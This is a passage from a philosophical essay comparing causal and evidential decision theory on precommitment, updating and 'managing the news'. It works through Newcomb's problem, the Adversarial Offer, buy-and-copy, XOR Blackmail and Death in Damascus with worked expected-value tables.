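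That answer works for a lock but less well for looser kinds of commitment. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two things that people call binding. In the first, an agent has extra acts available, such as using the lock, each of which takes her straight to the outcome that a certain plan would have produced. In the second, she just has the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Meacham argues that willpower by itself does not help a follower of a decision theory. If her plan agrees with the theory, she would have done the same without willpower. If it conflicts with the theory, then when the time comes to act she must either drop the plan or stop following the theory.

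Jan Betley, a reader, raised a similar point in a comment on *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021), an essay arguing that CDT is wrong. Betley asked how someone who has successfully committed herself to paying can be throwing money away when she pays, since she no longer has a decision to make. Carlsmith found this a useful way to look at it, but replied that we often do not think of commitment as literally removing choice. Keeping a promise, for example, is still a choice.

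If the commitment removes the choice, as a lock does, the critic of CDT has no choice on Friday to criticize. If it leaves the choice open, as a bare promise to oneself does, CDT implies that the agent should break the promise and take both boxes. Either way, CDT does not recommend giving up $1,000 for a mere sign. Precommitment therefore leads causal theorists to manage the news only in the broad sense. Lewis's complaint against EDT relies on the narrow sense, so a causal theorist can accept the lock and still make the complaint.

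Carlsmith rejects CDT, but he sees a weakness in another argument one-boxers might make, that one-boxing must be the better choice if CDT advises people to become one-boxers. If a powerful predictor paid millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, "but the Eiffel Tower stays put". He also suspects that much of the remaining dispute is verbal. All sides agree that the commitment is worth making and that it is better to be someone who can make it. They disagree about whether to call the later act rational, or irrational but the result of a disposition it was rational to acquire.

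### Binding after the prediction

Now suppose the offer of the lock comes as a surprise on Wednesday, when the boxes are already full or empty and the lock cannot change what is in them. The agent expected to be free to choose on Friday and to take both boxes, so she is 99% sure that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

| When the offer comes | Accept the lock | Stay free |
|---|---|---|
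| Monday, before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Wednesday, after the prediction | $10,000 | $11,000 |

As before, the $1,000 gap does not depend on how sure she is of what the predictor foresaw. She refuses the lock and would accept it only if someone paid her at least $1,000.

A follower of EDT who trusts herself to one-box on Friday will see no value in the lock on either Monday or Wednesday. If she fears that she will lose her nerve at the last moment and take both boxes, she will pay for it as readily on Wednesday as on Monday, because the predictor is right about 99% of the people who end up taking one box, including those who do so because of a lock. Followers of the two theories can therefore agree about the lock only before the prediction is made.

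A causal decision theorist may pay for a lock on one day and refuse it as a gift two days later, though the boxes and prizes are the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, criticize CDT severely but do not press this point. She has a good enough reason to change her mind, since committing herself affects what is in the box only before the predictor examines her, perhaps with a brain scan. They add that evidentialists would be hypocrites to object, because EDT leads to the same kind of reversal when both boxes are transparent. Before she looks, a follower of EDT will pay to commit herself to one box, since her commitment is evidence about what she will see. Once she has looked, committing herself would tell her nothing more about the contents, so she takes both boxes.

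Dates alone don't settle exactly when a causal theorist loses interest in the lock, because she might influence the prediction just by thinking. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a recent defence of CDT, describes a facility in which the predictor examines people in one room, fills the boxes, and only then sends them to a second room with plenty of time, pencils and paper. The order matters, Neal says, because deliberation before the prediction might causally influence it, and then CDT and EDT need not disagree. On Wolfgang Spohn's stronger view, as Neal reports it, the agent has in effect already decided before the prediction, even if she has never considered the question, because thinking about it later only reveals a view she already held. Neal replies that this contradicts the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.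 I would add only that this reply suits a predictor who is right 60% of the time better than one who is almost never wrong.

Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would be possible only if the predictor simulated the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious too on a functionalist view, on which a mind depends only on how a system works. The person deciding could not then tell whether she was the participant or the simulation. If she thinks the two equally likely and cares about what the participant wins, one-boxing has a 50% chance of putting $1,000,000 in the box and a 50% chance of costing $1,000. CDT itself therefore recommends one-boxing, without any precommitment and without treating the choice as evidence. Carlsmith doubts that this kind of uncertainty can solve CDT's problems in general, and it doesn't arise with a cruder predictor. In one of his examples,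 the predictor is the agent's great-grandfather, a fairly good judge of character who was right 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic before he died.

In Meacham's case, the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Even an agent who could bind herself at any moment of her life would be too late to influence the prediction, so if she follows CDT, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

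### Rewriting one's own decision rule

A lock deals with only one pair of boxes, so an agent who expected to meet many predictors might prefer to change her decision rule. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dweomite imagines two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who have just heard of Newcomb's problem. They agree that someone taken by surprise should two-box and that someone with advance notice should commit to one-boxing. Alice suggests that they commit now, in case they ever face the problem, and Bob thinks the commitment should cover the whole class of similar problems. After a good deal of mathematics, they arrive at something much like functional decision theory, without ever doubting that CDT is correct.

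Another reader, dxu, replied that they would not get that far. The rule that a follower of CDT would adopt for herself, known as "Son-of-CDT", still ignores correlations that existed before she adopted it. Alice and Bob would one-box if the predictor studied them after their conversation, but they would two-box if it studied them beforehand, even if it could have foreseen the conversation and its result.

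Suppose Alice rewrites her rule at seven in the morning. One predictor will examine her at eight. Another examined her at six, correctly worked out that she was about to rewrite her rule, and filled its boxes accordingly. Writing "one-box for the eight o'clock predictor" into the new rule will probably cause a box to be full. Writing "one-box for the six o'clock predictor" has no such effect, and it will cost her $1,000 when she opens the boxes. Since she is still following CDT as she writes, she includes only the first instruction, so her new rule treats predictors differently depending on whether they examined her before or after she wrote it.

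One of Carlsmith's cases shows the same division. Once a year, a predictor decides whether a householder would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. If it expects payment, it leaves the house alone. Otherwise it infests the house with termites, which do $1,000,000 of damage. Then it sends the letter. Carlsmith observes that followers of CDT ignore these letters and get termites every year. But suppose a follower of CDT learns of the scheme from her first letter and can sign an irrevocable payment order at her bank. She will refuse to pay this year, because paying can't change whether the termites are already there, whereas a follower of EDT would pay. The same day, she will sign an order to pay every letter from next year onwards, because the payments cost far less than the damage they prevent.

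The limit applies to copies as well as predictors. Carlsmith's main argument against CDT concerns a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone copies it exactly and puts the two copies far apart in identical surroundings. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Before the copying, a program that follows CDT would rewrite itself to send the money, because its copy would inherit the change and it would receive $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. After the copying, rewriting itself would change only its own behaviour and lose it $1,000, so it takes the $1,000, and so does its twin. Carlsmith thinks the case for sending the money is just as good after the copying, because the twins are bound to do the same thing, and this convinces him that CDT is wrong.

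A rule that treats two equally accurate predictors differently because of when they looked does not seem sane to dxu. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, described CDT as growing numb to whatever the agent can no longer influence. Rewriting the rule prevents further losses of this kind but does not undo earlier ones. A causal theorist can answer that the timing matters because her new rule has no effects before she adopts it. Whoever is right, the date in the rule counts against the idea that she is managing the news. One-boxing is an equally good sign with either predictor, so if she cared about signs, she would one-box for both.

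Rewriting one's rule in advance also carries a risk that a lock does not. Schwarz asks whether people who do not know what problems they will face should bind themselves to one-box just in case. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has predicted what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would two-box there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so if the demon is 99% reliable, people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem can expect $991,000 and people who would one-box can expect $11,000. Being a one-boxer therefore loses $980,000 in this case and gains $979,000 in the original, so the binding is worthwhile only if Newcomb's problem is more likely than Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz sees no way to tell which is more likely without knowing more about the world.

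A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that situations resembling Newcomb's problem are common, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz agreed that this might be so if people cared only about money and the like, but pointed out that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and one another. Both sides argue from how often each situation occurs and what a disposition would cause in it, as a causal theorist would want to do. The same reasoning can also favour refusing to pay, as in XOR Blackmail, where an agent who commits herself before any letter arrives will choose to ignore it.

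### Paying to prevent one's own purchase

In the cases so far, followers of CDT bind themselves in order to influence a prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case in which a follower of CDT pays to restrict what he does next even though the prediction has already been made.

They begin with a single choice, the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two boxes, each priced at $1, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. The seller has already predicted his choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so on average he gets back $0.75 for his $1 and loses $0.25. Under EDT, he should buy nothing.

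Under CDT, he should buy a box. He can buy at most one, so the seller has left at most one empty. His probabilities that the first box is empty and that the second is empty therefore add up to at most 1, so he must give at least one box a 50% chance or better of containing $3. Since buying that box cannot change what is inside, the expected value of the purchase under CDT is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. As soon as he has paid, he will treat his purchase as evidence like any other and conclude that the box is probably empty.

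The second version adds an opportunity to opt out. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the boxes go on sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he follows CDT and so will buy a box, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He has now certainly lost money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a diachronic Dutch book, a series of transactions that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

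The same purchase can be worth −$0.25 on Monday and $0.50 on Tuesday, even though he has learned nothing about the boxes in between. To see how, suppose there are 200 buyers like him, half of whom will buy each box, and, for simplicity, that the seller always predicts that a buyer will buy one box or the other.

| | Money in the first box | Money in the second box |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the first box | 25 | 75 |
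| Buys the second box | 75 | 25 |

Each box contains money for 100 of the 200 buyers, but only 50 buyers find money in the box they buy. On Tuesday, CDT has the buyer evaluate the first box using the figure of 100 out of 200, because buying it is one of his present options and he may not treat that choice as evidence of what the box contains. On Monday, he is asking what will happen if the sale goes ahead, so the relevant figure is 50 out of 200.

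This is an ordinary application of the CDT formula. On Monday the location of the money is an upstream factor, K, and Tuesday's purchase is a downstream factor, C. He gives each location a probability of 50%, whether or not he opts out. If the money is in the first box, he has a 25% chance of buying that box and gaining $2, and a 75% chance of buying the other and losing $1, which gives an expected loss of $0.25. The same holds if the money is in the second box. The correlation between his purchase and the prediction enters through P(C | K, A), the term that both theories share. If he left the correlation out, he would be ignoring the seller's accuracy, which he has no reason to doubt.

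Conditioning on a forecast act therefore differs from conditioning on a present option. The buyer's forecast does not change the probabilities of the upstream facts. He uses it only to judge how a future event that he can still prevent is likely to fit with them. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that on Monday CDT treats Tuesday's decision like any other random variable in the environment. They also consider a version in which the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, makes Monday's decision. She too pays $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes. Nobody would say that she was managing the news, and her husband reasons on Monday exactly as she does.

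His payment is also not news management in the narrow sense, because it cancels a sale that he has good reason to expect would have cost him more. It does not fit the broad sense well either, because the news he would most like to hear on Monday is that he will refuse to opt out and then buy nothing. A follower of EDT does exactly that. Precommitment has therefore not led the two to the same choice in this case, and the follower of CDT ends up poorer.

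Letting him bind himself on Monday would not fix this. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would avoid the certain loss if he could commit himself, because committing to buy nothing is better than paying to opt out. But CDT would not have him choose that commitment. Signing a contract on Monday to buy the first box is a present act, so he must evaluate it by the 100 out of 200, which makes it worth $0.50. He will therefore pay to prevent a purchase he merely expects to make, yet gladly sign a contract to make it, even though the seller is equally accurate in both cases.

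Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this much harder to defend than the reversal in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's attitude to the lock changes because she can no longer influence the prediction. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. His valuation changes only because a future act has become his present option.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz, a causal theorist, disputes the first step of Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument. They assume that the buyer uses the probabilities he had before he began to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT on which an option must still look best at the moment of choice. When the buyer is about to take the first box, he can tell that the seller probably foresaw this, so the second box looks better, and when he turns to the second, the first looks better. Buying nothing is no more stable, since both boxes would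 then probably be full. Schwarz advises the buyer to remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer finds money half the time and gains $0.50 on average, which is more than a follower of EDT gains, so he has no reason to opt out.

That defence depends on the buyer being hard to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right 51% of the time, she can make a profit by putting between $2 and about $2.04 in the box instead of $3. People are probably at least that predictable. One online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. The buyer could toss a coin, but a seller who saw him do it could empty both boxes.

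Schwarz accepts that no option is stable if the seller can foresee how the indecision will end. He is inclined to say that buying nothing is then better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who held that rationality doesn't settle the choice. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. On his account, paying the $0.20 makes sense only for a buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer think CDT itself is responsible for that foolishness. But both sides agree that on Monday, a buyer who expects to pick a box on Tuesday can treat that purchase as evidence of where the money is.

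## The view that updating on an observation is enough to manage the news

A follower of CDT who forecasts her own later choices will accept locks and pay her way out of bad purchases, but she will not pay for a mere sign. CDT also lets her update on observations, which looks more promising because what a person sees sometimes depends on what sort of chooser she is. For example, a blackmailer might write mostly to people who would pay. A follower of CDT who updates on having received the letter might reach EDT's advice without treating her present act as evidence.

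### Buying and copying

JesseClifton's remark that managing the news is simply what EDT does came in an online argument about updating. Finnveden, who started the argument and is sympathetic to EDT, thinks EDT works well for someone with many copies as long as she judges her options by her initial probabilities and uses what she sees only to work out which copies are deciding along with her. If she also revises those probabilities, she makes what look to him like "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors".

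In one of his examples, known in the exchange as "buy and copy", a woman cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. She has $10. She can donate it or buy a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. She can also make up to 1,000 copies of herself, at negligible cost, in any state of mind she likes. Suppose she adopts the policy of buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies in her current state of mind, wondering whether to buy a ticket.

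Judged in advance, the ticket is a bad purchase. Buying it gives the charity $1 on average, while not buying gives it $10, and the copies add nothing to the charity's expected gain. But if she follows the policy, she cannot tell whether she is the original before the draw or one of the copies after a win. SIA weights each outcome by the number of people in her present state of mind.

| | Ticket wins | Ticket loses |
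|---|---|---|
| Chance of the outcome | 1% | 99% |
| People in her present state of mind | 1,001 | 1 |
| Chance multiplied by people | 10.01 | 0.99 |

The probability of a win is therefore 10.01 out of 11, or 91%. A follower of EDT who accepts SIA expects the charity to receive $91 if she buys and copies, and $10 if she doesn't, so she buys. She is managing the news in the narrow sense, because she gives up $9 of expected donations for evidence that she has won a lottery whose odds she has not changed.

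The participants disagreed about what had gone wrong. JesseClifton agreed that buying the ticket is a bad choice, but attributed this to EDT managing the news, not to its combination with updating. Another participant asked whether EDT ever manages the news for reasons other than anthropic updating (revising one's beliefs in light of one's own existence or place in the world). This participant knew of no other cases and suggested that, if there are none, the combination is the problem after all. Clifton replied with the remark about what EDT does by definition. He added that XOR Blackmail also makes the silliness vivid, and that some of the oddity of buy and copy comes from SIA, which one should assess separately from any theory of choice.

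Clifton understood that agents following FDT and similar theories would not buy and copy, because they consider what would happen if they chose differently and so do not manage the news. He also wondered in passing whether someone could construct similar cases for those theories, but nobody took up the question.

An earlier lottery of this kind appears in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *The Anthropic Trilemma*. A person who exists as a computer program buys a ticket and suspends herself before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and merges them again. If it loses, the computer just wakes her. If the odds against her are a billion to one, and she expects to be any of the people who might wake with equal probability, she should be 99.9% confident of seeing a win. Yudkowsky asked what she should anticipate, and he disliked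 all the answers. One is that she can make herself experience winning by arranging to be copied. Another is that she should expect to see that she has won and then, a few seconds later, that she has lost. A third is that it makes no sense to anticipate any future person's experiences as one's own.

Finnveden's version turns this into a question about choice. His buyer doesn't care what anyone experiences, so the copies matter to her only as evidence. He also has to change what the copies believe. Yudkowsky's copies are created after the decision and know it. While Yudkowsky's buyer is deciding, she is therefore the only person with her evidence, whether or not the ticket will win, and SIA gives her the usual odds of a billion to one. Finnveden's copies believe that they are deciding too, so the policy affects what his buyer should believe when she chooses.

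### The same sum with the policy set by intervention

The $91 figure comes out even if the buyer never conditions on her own choice. Clifton blames EDT for the figure because EDT does condition on that choice. The calculation below is worked from the definitions, since nobody in the exchange makes it.

Suppose that an intervention, do(buy and copy), fixes her policy. The lottery still has a 1% chance of paying out. She then works out what the policy causes, which is 1,001 people in her state of mind if the ticket wins and one if it loses. Last, she updates on being in that state of mind. The numbers are exactly those in the table, and she is again 91% confident of a win:

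P(win | present evidence; do(buy and copy)) = 10.01 ÷ 11 = 0.91

If she does the same with the policy of not buying, the charity gets $10. Under the rule "set the policy by intervention, update, and choose the policy with the better result", she therefore buys the ticket. Without the update, she would compare $1 with $10 and keep the money. The updating changes her choice in this example, so the third participant seems to have the better argument.

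That depends on how she updates. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares rules for self-locating belief. One rule only discards worlds without her evidence, which leaves the chance of a win at 1%, since someone has her evidence either way. A follower of EDT who uses this rule doesn't buy, and neither does someone who sets her policy by intervention. Another rule uses the proportion of observations that match hers, and it gives nearly 91% if the world contains, say, a million other observations. Finnveden himself goes further and concludes from cases like this that a follower of EDT should not update on empirical evidence at all.

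CDT, however, gives her no reason to buy the ticket. It evaluates buying by what she can bring about now, given whatever she believes about her situation, and not by what would be true if her policy had been different all along. If she is the original, buying replaces a $10 donation with a 1% chance of $100, an expected loss of $9. If she is a copy, the draw is over, the charity has its $100, and we may assume that her choice has no effect.

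The numbers again depend on what she expects of herself. If she is sure that she follows the policy, SIA makes her 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, confident that she is a copy. If she is sure that she doesn't, she knows that she is the original.

| Expected donation | Sure that she buys and copies | Sure that she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | $91.00 | $1.00 |
| Keep the $10 for the charity | $91.82 | $10.00 |

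CDT compares the figures within a column, and keeping the money pays more in both columns. EDT compares the $91 at the top left with the $10 at the bottom right, much as it compares the confident one-boxer with the confident two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. The rule that sets her policy by intervention and then updates makes the same comparison between $91 and $10. Someone who uses that rule doesn't condition on her act, but she still compares two people in different situations.

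Updating can also cause a different problem, which is easy to mistake for news management. Finnveden and the others also discuss a bet on a mathematical statement that a person thinks is 50% likely to be true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time shows "true". She believes the universe is big enough to contain very many copies of her, each with her own calculator, and she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true", and if it is false, 1% do. She raises her confidence to 99%, then adds up the winnings of all the copies who will bet as she does. As a result, she will accept odds of up to 0.99 × 0.99 to 0.01 × 0.01, or 9,801 to 1. Before she sees the calculator's answer, however, a policy of betting whenever it shows "true" breaks even at 99 to 1.

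One participant finds the long odds reasonable, comparing the bet with a case that involves one person and one calculator. In that case, someone makes many clones of the person with 99% probability if the calculator is right and 1% probability if it is wrong. Seeing "true" is then good evidence both that the statement is true and that there are many copies of the person. Unlike the original bet, though, this case has a second random event, the cloning, which makes odds of about 9,800 to 1 correct even ex ante. The original bet involves only the calculators' reliability, which the participant has counted twice.

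Whoever is right about the bet, she does not place it to get evidence about the statement, since her confidence in the statement is 99% whether she bets or not. In buy and copy, by contrast, the policy helps determine who is there to observe, so it changes what the observation is evidence of. An update can bring news about a policy only if the policy had some influence on what she observed.

### Termites without copies

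Many people are suspicious of the whole argument because it involves copies. Another participant in the exchange says that nobody has experienced what happens when many copies of a person act at once, and so distrusts intuitions about such cases. But XOR Blackmail raises the same problem with only one householder and ordinary updating.

A householder hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it's true. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and works out whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. The letter explains all this and asks for the $1,000. Unlike the predictor in Carlsmith's yearly letter, who infests the houses of people who would refuse, this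 predictor has no influence on the termites. His forecast affects only who gets a letter.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and imagine 10,000 householders who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse.

| | Termites and a letter | Termites, no letter | No termites, a letter | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 who would pay | 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
| 10,000 who would refuse | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

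Each group has 100 infested houses. But everyone in the first group who receives a letter has a sound house, and everyone in the second group who receives one has termites.

Once the letter arrives, the expected loss under EDT is $1,000 if the recipient pays, since there are then certainly no termites, and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she should pay. Clifton is therefore right that EDT can manage the news without anthropic updating, at least if "anthropic" refers to counting observers, but the recipient has still updated on the letter.

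We can instead set her policy by intervention, again working from the definitions. Under do(policy of paying), the letter goes out only if the house is sound, so when she conditions on having received it, the probability of termites is zero. Under do(policy of refusing), the letter goes out only if there are termites, so their probability is one. The values are again $1,000 and $1,000,000, so she pays. She has spent $1,000 on evidence about whether the house has termites, which was already settled before the predictor got involved. This is news management in the narrow sense, even though she infers nothing from the act of paying. The result answers Clifton's question about counterfactual theories, since she will pay under any theory that sets the policy first and then updates on the letter.

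FDT is not necessarily such a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a follower of FDT refuses to pay, because her decision procedure has no influence on termites. They are right if she assesses the procedure's output by its effects across all the cases that might have arisen, or if she first updates on the letter and then asks what difference the output makes, holding the new probability of termites fixed. But if she supposes that her procedure outputs "pay", works out when the letter would have come, and only then updates on its arrival, she will pay like a follower of EDT, even though she is asking what would happen if she chose differently.

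Under CDT, she first conditions on having received the letter. Let t be the probability that she has termites, given the letter. It depends on how likely she thought she was to pay. If she had thought herself equally likely to pay or refuse, t is 1%, the same as before the letter. If she had given herself only a 1% chance of paying, t is 50%, and if she had been certain that she would refuse, t is 100%. Whatever t is, paying will not change it. The expected cost is t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and t × $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

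A real commitment in advance also favours refusing. If she can bind herself before the predictor examines her, she compares whole rows of the table. Termites cost her an average of $10,000 (1% of $1,000,000) whether or not she would pay. If she would pay, she also has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 to the predictor, which raises her expected loss to $10,990. She therefore commits to refusing, and if she expects that she would otherwise give in when the letter came, she will spend up to $990 to prevent it.

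The results for the four ways of choosing are as follows, with t again standing for the probability of termites given the letter.

| Way of choosing | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, after the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Set the policy, then update on the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| CDT, after the letter | t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | t × $1,000,000 | Refuse |
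| Bind oneself before the prediction | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |

Precommitment here works against news management. A causal theorist refuses whether or not she could have bound herself. The second row agrees with EDT, but it doesn't describe anything a person could do by binding herself in advance, because she wouldn't yet know that the letter will come.

This works even if the predictor is not very accurate, so it does not rely on infallibility, the sort of feature that made Isaacs and Levinstein prefer Torture as a case against EDT. Suppose the predictor foresees her response correctly 99% of the time and sometimes sends letters in error. Among people who would pay, about 0.01% of those who receive a letter have termites, compared with 50% among people who would refuse. Paying then appears to cost about $1,100 and refusing $500,000. With the same stakes, EDT and the rule in the second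 row both recommend paying as long as the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time. He still has to know a good deal about her house, but he needs to predict her response only slightly better than chance.

### The order of intervening and conditioning

The rule in the second row intervenes on what the agent does and conditions on what she has seen. CDT does both too, so it seems a causal theorist should accept the rule, but the order of the two steps causes a problem.

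Suppose a car fails to start exactly when its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each fault independently has a 10% chance. If the car won't start one morning, the chance that the battery is flat is 10 ÷ 19, or about 53%. If the owner then fills the tank, the chance is still 53%, because adding petrol doesn't affect the battery. She has conditioned first and intervened second. But if her brother had filled the tank the night before and the car still wouldn't start, the battery would certainly be flat. Here the intervention came first and the observation second. An owner who found that her car wouldn't start, but refused to fill the tank because a full tank would mean a flat battery, would be applying the second calculation to the first case.

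A householder who has just opened the letter is in the same position as the owner with the can, because she decides after the letter has gone out. The rule that first sets her policy instead treats her as though she had been a payer or a refuser since before the predictor looked, and had then received the letter.

We can state this exactly with mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a variable for the mechanism that determines each event. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli used these graphs to distinguish decision theories in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). In XOR Blackmail, an arrow runs from the policy to the prediction, and arrows run from the prediction and the termites to the letter. Arrows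 also run from the policy and the letter to the payment, and from the payment and the termites to the householder's losses. No arrow or chain of arrows leads from her policy to the termites.

Her policy and the termites are therefore independent until she learns something that depends on both, as the letter does. Once she conditions on the letter, information about her policy is also information about the termites, just as information about the tank is also information about the battery once the car has failed. Under EDT she gets that information from her act, which reveals her policy, while under the rule in the second row she has it by stipulation.

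The graph also explains why the order doesn't matter in ordinary statements of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for CDT intervenes on the act before conditioning on the observation, yet in their account CDT still refuses to pay. Because the payment comes after the letter and has no influence on it, intervening on the payment changes nothing about the letter or the termites, and she gets the same probability, t, whether she conditions before or after intervening. The policy, however, comes before the letter, so if she intervenes on it and then conditions, she is using the probability of termites in a situation where the letter was sent for a different reason.

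She can also update on the letter first and then intervene on her policy. This is the usual order for evaluating a counterfactual in Pearl's framework, where one updates on everything observed, changes the variable in question, and then works out what follows. After reading the letter, she gives termites probability t. If her policy had been to pay, she would have received no letter in the cases with termites and would have paid $1,000 in the rest, at an expected cost of t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. If her policy had been to refuse, the expected cost would have been t × $1,000,000. Refusing is cheaper unless she is certain of termites, in which case the costs are equal. The fault therefore comes from intervening on something that helped to produce the observation before updating on that observation, not from evaluating policies as such.

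The causalist reply follows from the formula for CDT. After the letter, the weight on each upstream factor becomes P(K | letter), which is the same for paying and refusing. The presence of termites is an upstream factor, since neither the agent's act nor her policy can affect it. But the rule in the second row gives it a weight of zero for one option and one for the other, which no causal theorist is committed to accepting. Since nothing in the graph influences the policy, P(K | letter; do(policy)) equals P(K | letter, policy), the weight an evidential theorist would use to compare policies. CDT, as Gallow describes it, ignores the evidence an act would give the agent about the world, so it should also ignore the evidence a policy would give her once the letter has come.

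I don't think a defender of the rule can justify evaluating the policy by saying that the predictor responded to it. That may be a good reason to evaluate policies, but a policy also affects who gets a letter, so someone who chooses policies for their effects has to count the householders who get none. Of the 10,000 who would pay, 100 have termites and get no letter. The rule leaves them out when it evaluates paying, although payers have termites as often as everyone else only if these 100 are included. If she counts them, she again compares $10,990 with $10,000, and she refuses.

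### Plans and their continuation

One can also compare the rules by asking whether a person who follows them will carry out her own plans. Schwarz examines how CDT fares in choices that unfold over time. In what he calls the most popular formulation of consistency, if a plan is choosable at the start, continuing it must be choosable at any later point, once she has carried out the earlier parts. He says it depends whether CDT always satisfies this condition.

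He does prove a more limited result. If a plan maximises causal expected utility conditional on the plan itself, then its continuation also maximises it conditional on the plan. "Conditional on the plan" means calculated with the probabilities of someone who believes she will follow the plan.

XOR Blackmail fits the result. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, assuming that the predictor has already made his forecast and is never wrong. A woman who expects to follow one plan asks what each plan would cost her.

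| What she expects to do, and when she asks | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay; before any letter | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| Refuse; before any letter | $10,010 | $10,000 |
| Pay; after the letter | $1,000 | $0 |
| Refuse; after the letter | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusing is cheaper in every row. The plan to refuse is best for someone who expects to follow it. It remains best when the letter comes, even though by then she is certain that she has termites, because paying would not get rid of them.

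A person who sets her policy by intervention and then updates doesn't do this. Before any letter arrives, she has nothing to update on, so she compares $10,990 with $10,000 and plans to refuse. When the letter arrives, she compares $1,000 with $1,000,000 and pays. She has followed the plan so far, which only required waiting, but now rejects the rest. The rule therefore fails the popular condition in a case where CDT satisfies it.

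CDT can also do worse, as in an example from the online discussion *CDT EDT UDT*. An absent-minded driver comes to two exits that look the same to her, and at the second she cannot remember having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1 to her, leaving at the second is worth nothing, and driving past both is worth 2. Obviously she should keep going. But suppose she follows CDT, updates by SIA, and expects to leave at every exit. Then she must be at the first one, because she would never reach the second. If she drove on now, she would leave at the next exit and get nothing, so she leaves here. Driving on is also a stable choice for someone who expects to drive on, and the complaint in the discussion is that this version of CDT allows the bad solution as well as the good one.

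The rule under which an agent pays the blackmailer avoids this difficulty. If the driver sets her policy to "drive on", she passes both exits and gets 2. If she sets it to "leave", she gets 1. Updating on being at an exit does no harm, because each policy leads to one certain outcome. CDT can go wrong here because it holds her other choice fixed, even though the same policy will produce both choices. She isn't choosing "drive on" merely as a sign of a good outcome, since the policy causes her to pass both exits.

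## The view that causal decision theorists should heed some of the news

Under CDT, an agent may not treat the act she is choosing as evidence, but she may notice which way she is leaning. Her probabilities for the facts upstream of her act then shift with her leaning. This shift never changes what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, but it does in other problems. Some philosophers who agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news have concluded from these problems that CDT leaves out too much of it.

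### Death in Damascus

The best-known case comes from Gibbard and Harper. An agent must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is already waiting in the city where he predicted she would go. She dies if she goes to that city and lives if she goes to the other. Nothing she does now can change where he is. Gallow uses a version in which Death tends to guess Damascus. If she goes to Damascus, Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus, but if she goes to Aleppo, he is only 60% likely to be in Aleppo. Living is worth 10 to her and dying is worth 0.

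Let a be the probability she gives to going to Aleppo. Her probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.6 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.5a. Under CDT, the two journeys are worth:

Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.5a) = 9 − 5a

Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.5a) = 1 + 5a

| Her probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | 6 |

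If she is sure that she will go to Damascus, Aleppo looks much safer. As she sets out for Aleppo, she grows more confident that Death foresaw it, and once her confidence passes 80%, CDT recommends Damascus. This reversal disturbs Gallow because it is predictable. She could have worked out before leaving that choosing Aleppo would make her think Death was there, yet CDT treats that thought as a new reason to reconsider. He holds that a theory of rational choice should use such information from the start.

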